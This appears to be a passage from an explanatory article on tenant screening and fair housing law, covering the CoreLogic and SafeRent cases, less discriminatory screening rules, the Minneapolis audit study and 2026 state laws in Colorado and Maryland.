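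She had trouble getting Mikhail's file from CoreLogic too. The company first asked for a power of attorney, which he could not give because of his injury. It later agreed to accept the certificate naming her his conservator (Connecticut's term for a legal guardian), but only if the official seal was visible, which it wasn't on the copies she sent.

Carmen and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued CoreLogic in 2018. They argued that rejecting people over criminal records disproportionately hurt Black and Hispanic applicants, and that CrimSAFE made this possible. After a ten-day trial without a jury, the judge ruled in July 2023 that the Fair Housing Act didn't apply to CoreLogic, because landlords made the decisions. The judge did find that the company had violated the Fair Credit Reporting Act by asking for a document that Carmen couldn't provide, and awarded $1,000 plus punitive damages.

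On February 20, 2026, the Second Circuit ruled on the appeal and disagreed with the trial court about whom the Fair Housing Act covers. The Act doesn't exempt any class of defendant, so a company can be liable even if it isn't a landlord and doesn't make the final decision. Courts have applied it to banks, insurers and real estate agents, for example.

CoreLogic still won, because the appeals court agreed that it had not caused Mikhail's rejection. The applicant has to prove *proximate cause*, a direct relation between the defendant's conduct and the harm, and it isn't enough that the harm was foreseeable. The court held that the harm must come at the first step after the defendant's conduct, but here several choices by WinnResidential came in between: which records counted, who could see them, and whether to reject Mikhail. By default, the report included an instruction to "verify the applicability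 of these records to your applicant", but the leasing agent didn't do so.

Carmen's lawyers had four answers to this, and the court rejected them all:

- *CrimSAFE made housing harder to get.* The court replied that countless things do, and that the Act doesn't provide a remedy for all of them.
- *CoreLogic could have left out old records and charges without a conviction.* Federal law allows companies to report charges for seven years, and the court held that supplying lawful information doesn't in itself violate the Act.
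- *CoreLogic kept the details from the staff who needed them.* CrimSAFE gives every user full access by default, and WinnResidential had changed the setting.
- *WinnResidential was only carrying out CoreLogic's judgment.* Under what lawyers call the "cat's paw" theory, an employer can be liable for firing someone because of a biased supervisor's false report. The court said that the theory didn't fit, because the information was accurate and the screening policies were WinnResidential's own.

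The court also reversed the award under the Fair Credit Reporting Act because Carmen couldn't show that CoreLogic's earlier mistake had kept the file from her. She never sent a copy with a visible seal, even after CoreLogic told her it was necessary.

The Fair Housing Center lost for a separate reason. Following a 2024 Supreme Court decision, the Second Circuit held that an advocacy group can't "spend its way into standing" by investigating a company and educating people about it. The group must show that the company directly harmed the group's own activities. This makes it harder for groups like the Center to sue in their own name, and leaves more of these lawsuits to individual renters. Few renters are able to sue, since hardly any know which company screened them.

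The court did not decide whether WinnResidential's criteria had a disparate impact, whether WinnResidential could justify them, or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed, so its ruling is not a finding that CrimSAFE is fair.

### Who set the criteria and who decided

The two products left different choices to the landlord, which helps explain the different results.

| | SafeRent Score | CrimSAFE |
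|---|---|---|
| What counts against an applicant | SafeRent decides | The landlord chooses from CoreLogic's categories |
| How much each item counts | SafeRent decides and doesn't disclose it | The landlord decides which records are disqualifying |
| What else the landlord sets | A minimum score | The lookback period and who sees the details |
| Who accepts or rejects | The landlord | The landlord |
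| What the court relied on | The tenants' allegations | Evidence from a trial |
| Result for the vendor | Claims could proceed, then a settlement | Not liable |

The rulings don't strictly contradict each other, because Louis and Douglas only had to describe a plausible case, while Carmen Arroyo had to prove hers. Neither court has to follow the other, because Massachusetts is outside the Second Circuit. SafeRent's settlement set no precedent on whether vendors are liable.

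It isn't clear whether Louis would have won under the Second Circuit's reasoning. SafeRent could say that it didn't directly cause the harm because Metropolitan chose the minimum score and rejected her. Louis could answer that the court cleared CoreLogic partly because the screening policies "did not originate with CoreLogic", whereas SafeRent wrote the formula for its score and Metropolitan claimed that it couldn't override the result. A landlord who always follows the score exercises no independent judgment that could break the link between the vendor and the rejection. Louis has the better argument, but she would have to prove that Metropolitan relied on the score alone, and a vendor can weaken that claim by telling landlords in every report to decide for themselves.

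Landlords and vendors can each blame the other for a denial. In its answer to Carmen's state complaint, WinnResidential denied knowing the facts behind Mikhail's record, because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. CoreLogic said that WinnResidential made the decision. Metropolitan told Louis that the screening service had denied her, while SafeRent told the court that landlords are the ones who deny applicants.

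The landlord has a weaker legal defense than the vendor. He is the one who refuses to rent, so his conduct directly causes the harm, and disparate-impact liability doesn't depend on what he knew or intended. A landlord who rejects Angela because he trusts the software is no safer from liability than one who wrote the seven-year rule himself. The Second Circuit's decision may even increase the landlord's risk, since it cleared the vendor by emphasizing how much the landlord controlled.

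There are good reasons to hold the landlord responsible rather than the vendor. The landlord knows the building and can meet the applicant, and he could have set CrimSAFE to ignore charges without a conviction. If vendors were liable for every client's settings, they might refuse to report records that some landlords have sound reasons to see. This argument is convincing when the landlord makes real choices, but less so when he accepts the vendor's default settings or when the vendor won't tell him how it calculates the score.

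Making only the landlord liable also makes evidence harder to get. If Angela's landlord gets 40 applications a year, that is too few to show whether his rule rejects Black applicants more often, although she could use local court records to argue that it predictably will. The vendor may have scored hundreds of thousands of people, but because she isn't suing the vendor, she would have to persuade a court to order it to share its data. The landlord would also struggle to justify the score, because he doesn't know how it works or how well it predicts.

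Even if she wins, the judgment applies to only one landlord, and others can keep using the same default rule until somebody sues them. The settlement with SafeRent changed the information landlords across the country receive about voucher holders, which a case against Metropolitan alone could not have done.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't fill this gap, because an accurate report can still lead to an unfair rejection. Mikhail Arroyo did have a pending charge, and Angela's former landlord did file to evict her.

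## Less discriminatory ways to judge an applicant

Correcting errors isn't always enough, because an accurate file can still lead to an unfair rejection. The landlord may also need a less discriminatory alternative, a rule that serves the same legitimate aim with a smaller disparity. Landlords and vendors can look for one before anyone sues.

### How to compare two rules

The search takes four steps:

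1. State the aim as something that can happen in a tenancy, such as "the tenant leaves owing rent", rather than as "tenant quality".
2. List rules or models that might serve that aim.
3. Estimate how well each one serves it, and what share of each group it rejects.
4. Among those that serve the aim about equally well, choose the one with the smallest disparity.

The invented landlord rejects anyone with an eviction filing. Groups A and B each had 1,000 renters and the same number behind on rent, but previous landlords had filed against twice as many people in group B. Since the invented landlord wants to avoid unpaid rent, he could instead count only court judgments that the tenant still hasn't paid. Suppose 15 people in group A and 20 in group B have one.

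| | Any eviction filing | Unpaid judgments only |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected from group A | 30 (3%) | 15 (1.5%) |
| Rejected from group B | 60 (6%) | 20 (2%) |
| Gap between the groups | 3 points | 0.5 points |
| Accepted in total | 1,910 | 1,965 |

The narrower rule accepts 55 more people, 40 of them from group B. These 55 either had cases that ended without a judgment against them or later paid what the court ordered. Angela Brown would also pass. A small gap remains because landlords can win a judgment only after filing, so those who sue more readily also win more judgments.

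### What the narrower rule misses

The landlord will want to know how many of those 55 people would default on their rent. All of them had once fallen behind, so they are probably riskier than average.

In Experian's data, about 6 percent of residents with no bad rental history defaulted, compared with 23 percent of those with one past rent debt. These rates suggest that roughly 3 to 13 of the 55 would default. If 7 percent of the other 1,910 tenants default (134 people), the landlord's overall default rate would be between 7.0 and 7.5 percent.

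Whether that is worth it depends on how quickly the landlord can find someone else. Suppose a default costs him eight months' rent, roughly the cost of an eviction, and turning someone away leaves the apartment empty for an extra month. He should accept anyone whose risk of default is less than 12.5 percentage points above the next applicant's, because one month's rent is 12.5 percent of eight months' rent. If the next applicant's risk is 7 percent, he should accept someone with a 15 percent risk but not someone with a 23 percent risk. If he could fill the apartment within a week, the margin would shrink to about 3 points. The narrower rule therefore costs landlords most in a housing shortage, which is also when rejected tenants have the fewest other places to go.

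*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes the alternative required by law as one that would serve the firm's goals "equally well". On a strict reading, a rule that leads to even one extra default fails. But the number of defaults among 1,965 tenants would vary by about 11 in either direction by chance, so this landlord could never detect three more. Thirteen more would also be hard to detect, although he would still have to pay for them. He could reduce the number of extra defaults by asking the 55 for proof that they had paid their rent for the past year.

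### Why equally accurate models differ

A vendor with a statistical score can search in the same way, and it has many more candidate models to choose from. Here are two invented models, each tested on 1,000 applicants from each group. In each group, 100 applicants would default.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected from group A | 80 | 110 |
| Rejected from group B | 160 | 130 |
| Rejected in total | 240 | 240 |
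| Would have defaulted, among those rejected | 120 | 120 |
| Defaults among the 1,760 accepted | 80 | 80 |

Both models accept the same number of people and miss the same number of defaults, so a landlord would have no financial reason to prefer either. But the gap between the groups is 8 points under model 1 and 2 points under model 2.

Models that predict default about equally well can make mistakes about different applicants, because the records in an applicant's file contain much of the same information. Someone short of money may have a late card payment, an old medical debt and a low bank balance, and a model can rely on any of them with about the same accuracy. If medical debts are more common in one racial group, a model that relies on them will make more of its mistakes about people in that group. Researchers call the existence of many equally good models *model multiplicity*.

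Black, Koepke and Kim (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity "almost always exists". In their view, it makes little sense for a housing provider to call a model necessary if a reasonable effort would have found a fairer one that works as well. They want the companies that develop and use these systems to search for fairer models, which is sensible in tenant screening because the vendor has the data and the applicant has almost none. Koepke works for Upturn, which campaigns against many uses of screening records, but the statistical claim doesn't depend on that.

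The less discriminatory model that "almost always exists" might be only slightly less discriminatory. If people in one group default more often, no search among accurate models will eliminate the gap. The narrower eviction rule rejects nobody new, but model 2 turns away 20 additional reliable applicants from group A while turning away 20 fewer from group B.

### Objections to searching

A vendor that builds a screening score normally trains many versions anyway and keeps the most accurate. Comparing the versions' racial disparities adds some work, mostly in finding out or estimating applicants' race. A landlord with 12 apartments can't do this, but he could ask his vendor how many applicants each of its standard rules rejects.

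The margin of error on model 2's 2-point gap is about 3 points either way with 1,000 applicants in each group, and 0.3 points with 100,000 in each. A vendor that compares 300 models on a small sample will probably find one whose gap looks tiny by luck, so it should check the model it chooses on applicants it did not use in the search.

If a vendor looking for a less discriminatory model measures accuracy by eviction filings, the bias in those filings will distort its search. A model that accepts reliable tenants whose landlords sue readily will look inaccurate, because some of those tenants will be sued again. The vendor might then reject the fairest model it tested.

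*The use of race.* Measuring a racial disparity requires data on race, and critics object that choosing a model for its racial effect is itself a racial choice. HUD's complaint about "racial balancing" applies here. Defenders reply that the chosen model never receives an applicant's race and treats everyone with the same file alike, unlike a model that sets a lower cutoff for Black applicants. This reply is convincing when the new rule drops something uninformative, such as a dismissed case. It is less convincing when a vendor picks model 2 over model 1 solely for the racial totals, since the 20 reliable people from group A who lose out could fairly ask why. The vendor would have a stronger case if it could show that model 2 also relied on better evidence about rent.

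*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* reports that by late 2024, various federal and state regulators had told firms to search for less discriminatory alternatives while developing their algorithms. Federal pressure to do so has probably weakened since the April 2025 executive order against disparate impact liability.

### Changing which records count

Most landlords don't build models, so the practical alternatives are simpler changes to what they count.

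The evidence for shorter lookback periods is best for criminal records. Warren found no significant effect on Minnesota tenancies from felonies more than five years old or misdemeanors more than two years old. Minneapolis has restricted tenant screening since June 2020, but it lets landlords consider older convictions than these. McKay and Leo (2023), in *Unintended consequences of limiting rental screening*, list the city's lookback periods as seven years for felonies, ten for certain more serious convictions, and three for misdemeanors and evictions. They also list a ban on using credit scores.

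Before the ordinance passed, the landlord group MHA called it "unproven and flawed" and wanted more research on reoffending and on residents' behavior, according to MinnPost's *Minneapolis holds first public hearing on controversial tenant screening proposals* (2019). The complaint was fair, because supporters across the country were relying heavily on Warren's one study. The City of Minneapolis also argued that stable housing makes people less likely to commit crimes. If so, the whole city benefits, but the landlord who rents to someone with a recent conviction takes most of the risk.

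Landlords have even less evidence for how far back to look at evictions, because nobody has measured how quickly an old filing stops predicting missed rent. A shorter lookback period also may not change the ratio between groups' rejection rates. If a seven-year rule rejects 12 percent of Black applicants and 6 percent of white applicants, and a three-year rule rejects 6 and 3 percent, the gap is halved but Black applicants are still rejected twice as often.

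Minneapolis also bars landlords from considering arrests that didn't lead to a conviction. Some people whose charges were dismissed did commit the crime, so landlords lose a little information. But an arrest record doesn't show which people those are, and for drug offenses it partly reflects where the police were looking. Warren tested only convictions, so support for this rule rests more on reasoning than on data.

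A court can keep dismissed eviction cases from landlords by sealing them, but it has to seal each case as soon as the landlord files it. Liao and colleagues found that sealing Illinois cases retroactively was ineffective.

Replacing general credit with rent-payment history is the most promising change, because it could help landlords as well as tenants. In Experian's data, bad rental history predicted defaults even among people with similar credit scores. But hardly any renters have their payments on file, so Angela would have to prove her 72 months of rent payments with bank statements or receipts, and the landlord would have to be willing to read them.

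St. Paul now requires landlords to consider applicants who earn less than the minimum income but can show a history of paying rent successfully, according to Axios' *Renter protections return to St. Paul* (2025). The rule adds evidence rather than removing it. A tenant who has paid $1,200 a month for three years on a low income has shown that she can afford that rent, whereas an income ratio only estimates it. The rule doesn't help first-time renters, and a landlord could reasonably worry if the new rent is much higher than the old.

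### Changing how the landlord decides

A landlord using conditional offers checks everything else and makes an offer before looking at the applicant's criminal record. The Vera Institute of Justice, a criminal justice reform group, describes this process as a common feature of "fair chance" housing laws. If the landlord then withdraws the offer, the applicant knows the record was the reason, which would make the decision much easier to challenge.

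Enterprise Community Partners, a housing nonprofit, objects that such laws "often do nothing more than delay potential discrimination". It also says it's unclear whether screening companies in most of these places leave out records older than the law allows, although they have the technology to do so. The objection about delay is right for laws that control only when a landlord can check a record. *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?* (Weiss, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), a study of similar laws for employers, distinguishes a "screening ban", which governs when an employer can ask about a record, from a "use prohibition", which governs when the record can justify withdrawing an offer. If a law requires a conditional offer but doesn't limit how landlords use records, applicants get a clearer explanation but may still be rejected. Landlords may also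 have to hold an apartment while they run another check.

Individual review means someone considers the circumstances before rejecting an applicant. Minneapolis lets landlords do this instead of following its fixed limits on criminal records.

The evidence for individual review is weaker than its popularity suggests. In So's experiment, giving landlords the details of a dismissed case or an old arrest hardly changed how many applicants they accepted. *Impact Evaluation Study of the Oakland and Berkeley Fair Chance Housing Ordinances* (2024) recounts that Oakland's council, when writing its ordinance, considered evidence that merely seeing a criminal record would likely bias a landlord. Review would probably work better if landlords asked every applicant the same questions and wrote down why they made each exception, but no study here tests whether that reduces disparities.

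Notice and a right to correct errors are the easiest changes to defend, since landlords gain nothing from rejecting people over false information. But applicants need that chance before the landlord decides. The Thurgood Marshall Institute, the research arm of the civil rights group LDF, describes the case of Marckus Williams, a Black business owner who applied to rent homes in Indiana in 2022. He says that two large landlords rejected him over inaccurate conviction records, and that the denials continued after he sent in his expungement papers. His lawsuits contain allegations, not findings. Still, a landlord who had to show applicants the report and wait a few days before deciding would catch some of these errors. Notice and correction would not help Angela if her filing is already accurate.

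### The Minneapolis experiment

Limits on records could also increase statistical discrimination if landlords who can't check an applicant's history guess it from race instead. Gorzig and Rho (2026), in *The impact of renter protection policies on rental housing discrimination*, tested whether this happened in Minneapolis.

The researchers posed as renters and emailed landlords about more than 6,700 listings in Minneapolis and neighboring St. Paul, which had no such limits in force. They sent the emails during the six months before the policy took effect and the six months after. The renter's name was the landlord's only clue to race and sex. The names were typically white, African American or Somali, with Somali names included because Minnesota has the country's largest Somali population. The researchers registered their plan in January 2020, in *What is the impact of ban-the-box on housing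 discrimination?*, so they couldn't choose a convenient outcome after seeing the results. They also tested the names beforehand to avoid signaling social class.

The calculation compares changes in the two cities:

effect = change in Minneapolis's racial gap − change in St. Paul's racial gap

Suppose that the rate of positive replies in Minneapolis was 4 points higher for white names than for Black names before the policy and 12 points higher afterward, while the gap in St. Paul went from 5 points to 3. The gap grew by 8 points in Minneapolis and shrank by 2 in St. Paul, so the policy's effect would be 8 − (−2), or 10 points. Subtracting St. Paul's change removes anything that affected both cities equally, such as the pandemic.

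Cohen reports in Vox that discrimination against both Black and Somali applicants in Minneapolis rose by more than 10 percentage points relative to St. Paul. That is nearly twice the average gap between Black and white names in the national test by Christensen and colleagues. For Minneapolis apartments with at least two bedrooms, positive replies fell for Black and Somali names and rose for white ones. *The Impact of Limiting Applicant Information on Rental Housing Discrimination*, a summary of the study, adds that discrimination increased most against men and in historically Black neighborhoods. The researchers' abstract reports the increase only for men, so the evidence about women is weaker.

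This is good evidence that the policy hurt some of the people it was supposed to help. It has several limits, though:

- It measures first replies, not who got an apartment. Someone with an eight-year-old felony might get fewer replies than before but finally pass the background check. The study can't show whether the policy helped such people more than it hurt others.
- The policy restricted credit scores, evictions, criminal records and income minimums together, and also capped security deposits. Any of these could have made landlords more cautious.
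- Minneapolis police murdered George Floyd in late May 2020, days before the policy began. Both cities saw unrest, but Minneapolis saw more, and that could have changed how its landlords responded to Black applicants.
- St. Paul's council passed many of the same protections in 2020, before repealing them in 2021. Some of its landlords may have started to adjust, which would make the comparison less clean.
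- Six months may be too short to show how landlords behave once they are used to the rules.

Supporters of these laws can point to Rho's suggestion that more housing might have changed the outcome, because landlords "would have less room to discriminate if they were competing with more landlords", as the University of St. Thomas quotes her. Ignoring an email because of the name on it is also already illegal, so a city could send its own test emails and prosecute landlords who discriminate. It would need to send many, because landlords also ignore many emails from white applicants.

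Replacing information about an applicant, for example with proof of past rent payments, is better than only removing it because landlords then have less reason to guess.

Gorzig and Rho also studied landlords whom the city forced to do without records they wanted to see. A landlord who decides that dismissed filings are uninformative has no reason to guess at what they would show. The experiment is therefore a much stronger argument against broad legal bans than against the unpaid-judgment rule, at least where landlords adopt that rule voluntarily.

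Landlords also argue that limits on screening raise rents. A study by NMHC (2025), a trade group for apartment owners, used about two decades of rents from hundreds of metropolitan areas to examine four kinds of regulation, including screening limits. It concluded that some of these rules raise rents, especially for lower-income renters. City Journal, apparently describing the same study, puts the increase from screening bans at about 3 percent, or a few hundred dollars a year. This is plausible, because landlords who expect more losses will try to recover them by charging all tenants more. But cities often pass tenant protections when rents are already climbing, so it is hard to tell whether the rules caused the increase, and NMHC's members have an interest in the result.

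### State and local laws in 2026

Some of these laws have also faced constitutional challenges. In 2017, Seattle banned landlords from asking about criminal history at all, and a federal appeals court later struck down that part of the law. In St. Paul, landlords argued that the city's 2020 ordinance violated their free speech and property rights. A federal judge questioned its constitutionality in April 2021, and the council repealed it by four votes to three that June. The Consumer Data Industry Association called this an important victory and said many fair chance laws are unconstitutional. But the St. Paul ruling was preliminary, and limiting how landlords use a record raises different issues from banning them from asking about it.

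New York City's Fair Chance for Housing Act lets landlords look back only a short time when checking for convictions. Nearly 750,000 people in the city have a conviction, according to *New law gives NYC renters who have served time a fair chance* (Karp, 2025). Colorado and Maryland considered four bills on tenant screening in 2026, and three became law.

| Bill | Outcome | Takes effect | Main subject |
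|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB26-1196 | Signed June 2, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Notice of data and criteria |
| Maryland SB 937 | Signed May 26, 2026 | October 1, 2026 | Criminal records |
| Maryland HB 315 | Signed May 26, 2026 | October 1, 2026 | Voucher holders' credit and rent reporting |
| Maryland HB 313 | Died in a Senate committee | n/a | Screening reports and eviction records |

According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Tenant Data Information* (2026), Colorado's law will require landlords to include on every rental application the data they will try to obtain, a general description of the factors that count, and the name of any outside screening company. This is useful because hardly any renters know which company screened them. But a landlord can comply by writing "rental history" on the form and still reject everyone with an eviction filing. The law also requires landlords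 to remove personal identifying information from documents they file in eviction cases. This protects tenants' privacy, but if screening companies lose details such as dates of birth, they could find it harder to match court records to the right person.

The *Maryland Fair Chance Housing Act* (2026) limits when landlords can ask about criminal records and which ones they can consider. Before making a conditional offer, a landlord can ask only about a short list of serious crimes, such as murder, human trafficking and sex offenses. After the offer, the landlord can run a check and consider felony convictions from the past five years. Applicants can respond with evidence of errors, rehabilitation or other mitigating factors. If the landlord withdraws the offer, the applicant is entitled to a specific written reason and can ask for a reassessment. The landlord must then consider, among other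 factors, how serious the crime was, how long ago it happened and how old the applicant was at the time.

The five-year limit closely matches Warren's findings on felonies. The Act also addresses one of landlords' main worries by barring lawsuits against them merely for renting to a person with a criminal record or for skipping the background check.

The voucher law, *Discrimination in Housing for Income–Based Housing Subsidies and Positive Rental History Reporting* (2026), would help Angela more. A Maryland landlord can't reject her because of her credit score, or because of debts from a period when she is confirmed to have had no voucher. The landlord can still check that she earns enough to cover her own share of the rent. If the landlord usually requires an income of three times the rent, and she pays $400 of a $1,500 rent, she needs to earn $1,200 a month instead of $4,500. Landlords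 can also still reject a voucher holder over a bad reference or a history of violating leases or damaging property, which is the evidence most closely related to good standing.

The same law requires landlords with six or more rental homes to offer to report tenants' on-time rent payments to a credit bureau or similar company. For leases that began before October 2026, they have until January 1, 2027, to make the offer. The reports include only full, on-time payments, so a late or partial payment can't directly damage a tenant's file. However, a gap in the file might mean that the tenant paid late, never signed up, or rented from a small landlord. If most reliable tenants sign up, future landlords may treat a gap as a bad sign. Landlords can charge tenants what the reporting costs them, up to $10 a month, and this fee may deter the tenants who most need a better record.

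The failed bill, HB 313, dealt most directly with records like Angela's. It would have required landlords to give specific reasons for a rejection and tell applicants of their right to dispute the report. It would also have restricted the use of eviction records that a court had shielded from public view or that didn't show how the case ended, and required screening companies to state the outcome clearly (Maryland General Assembly, *Landlord and Tenant*, 2026). The House passed it 96 to 36 in March, according to LegiScan, but it never got out of committee in the Senate. Neither of Maryland's new laws specifically limits how landlords use eviction filings. The state also requires a reusable screening report, which an applicant orders and pays for, to include seven years of eviction history. A Maryland landlord who has to ignore Angela's credit score could therefore still try to reject her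 under the seven-year rule.
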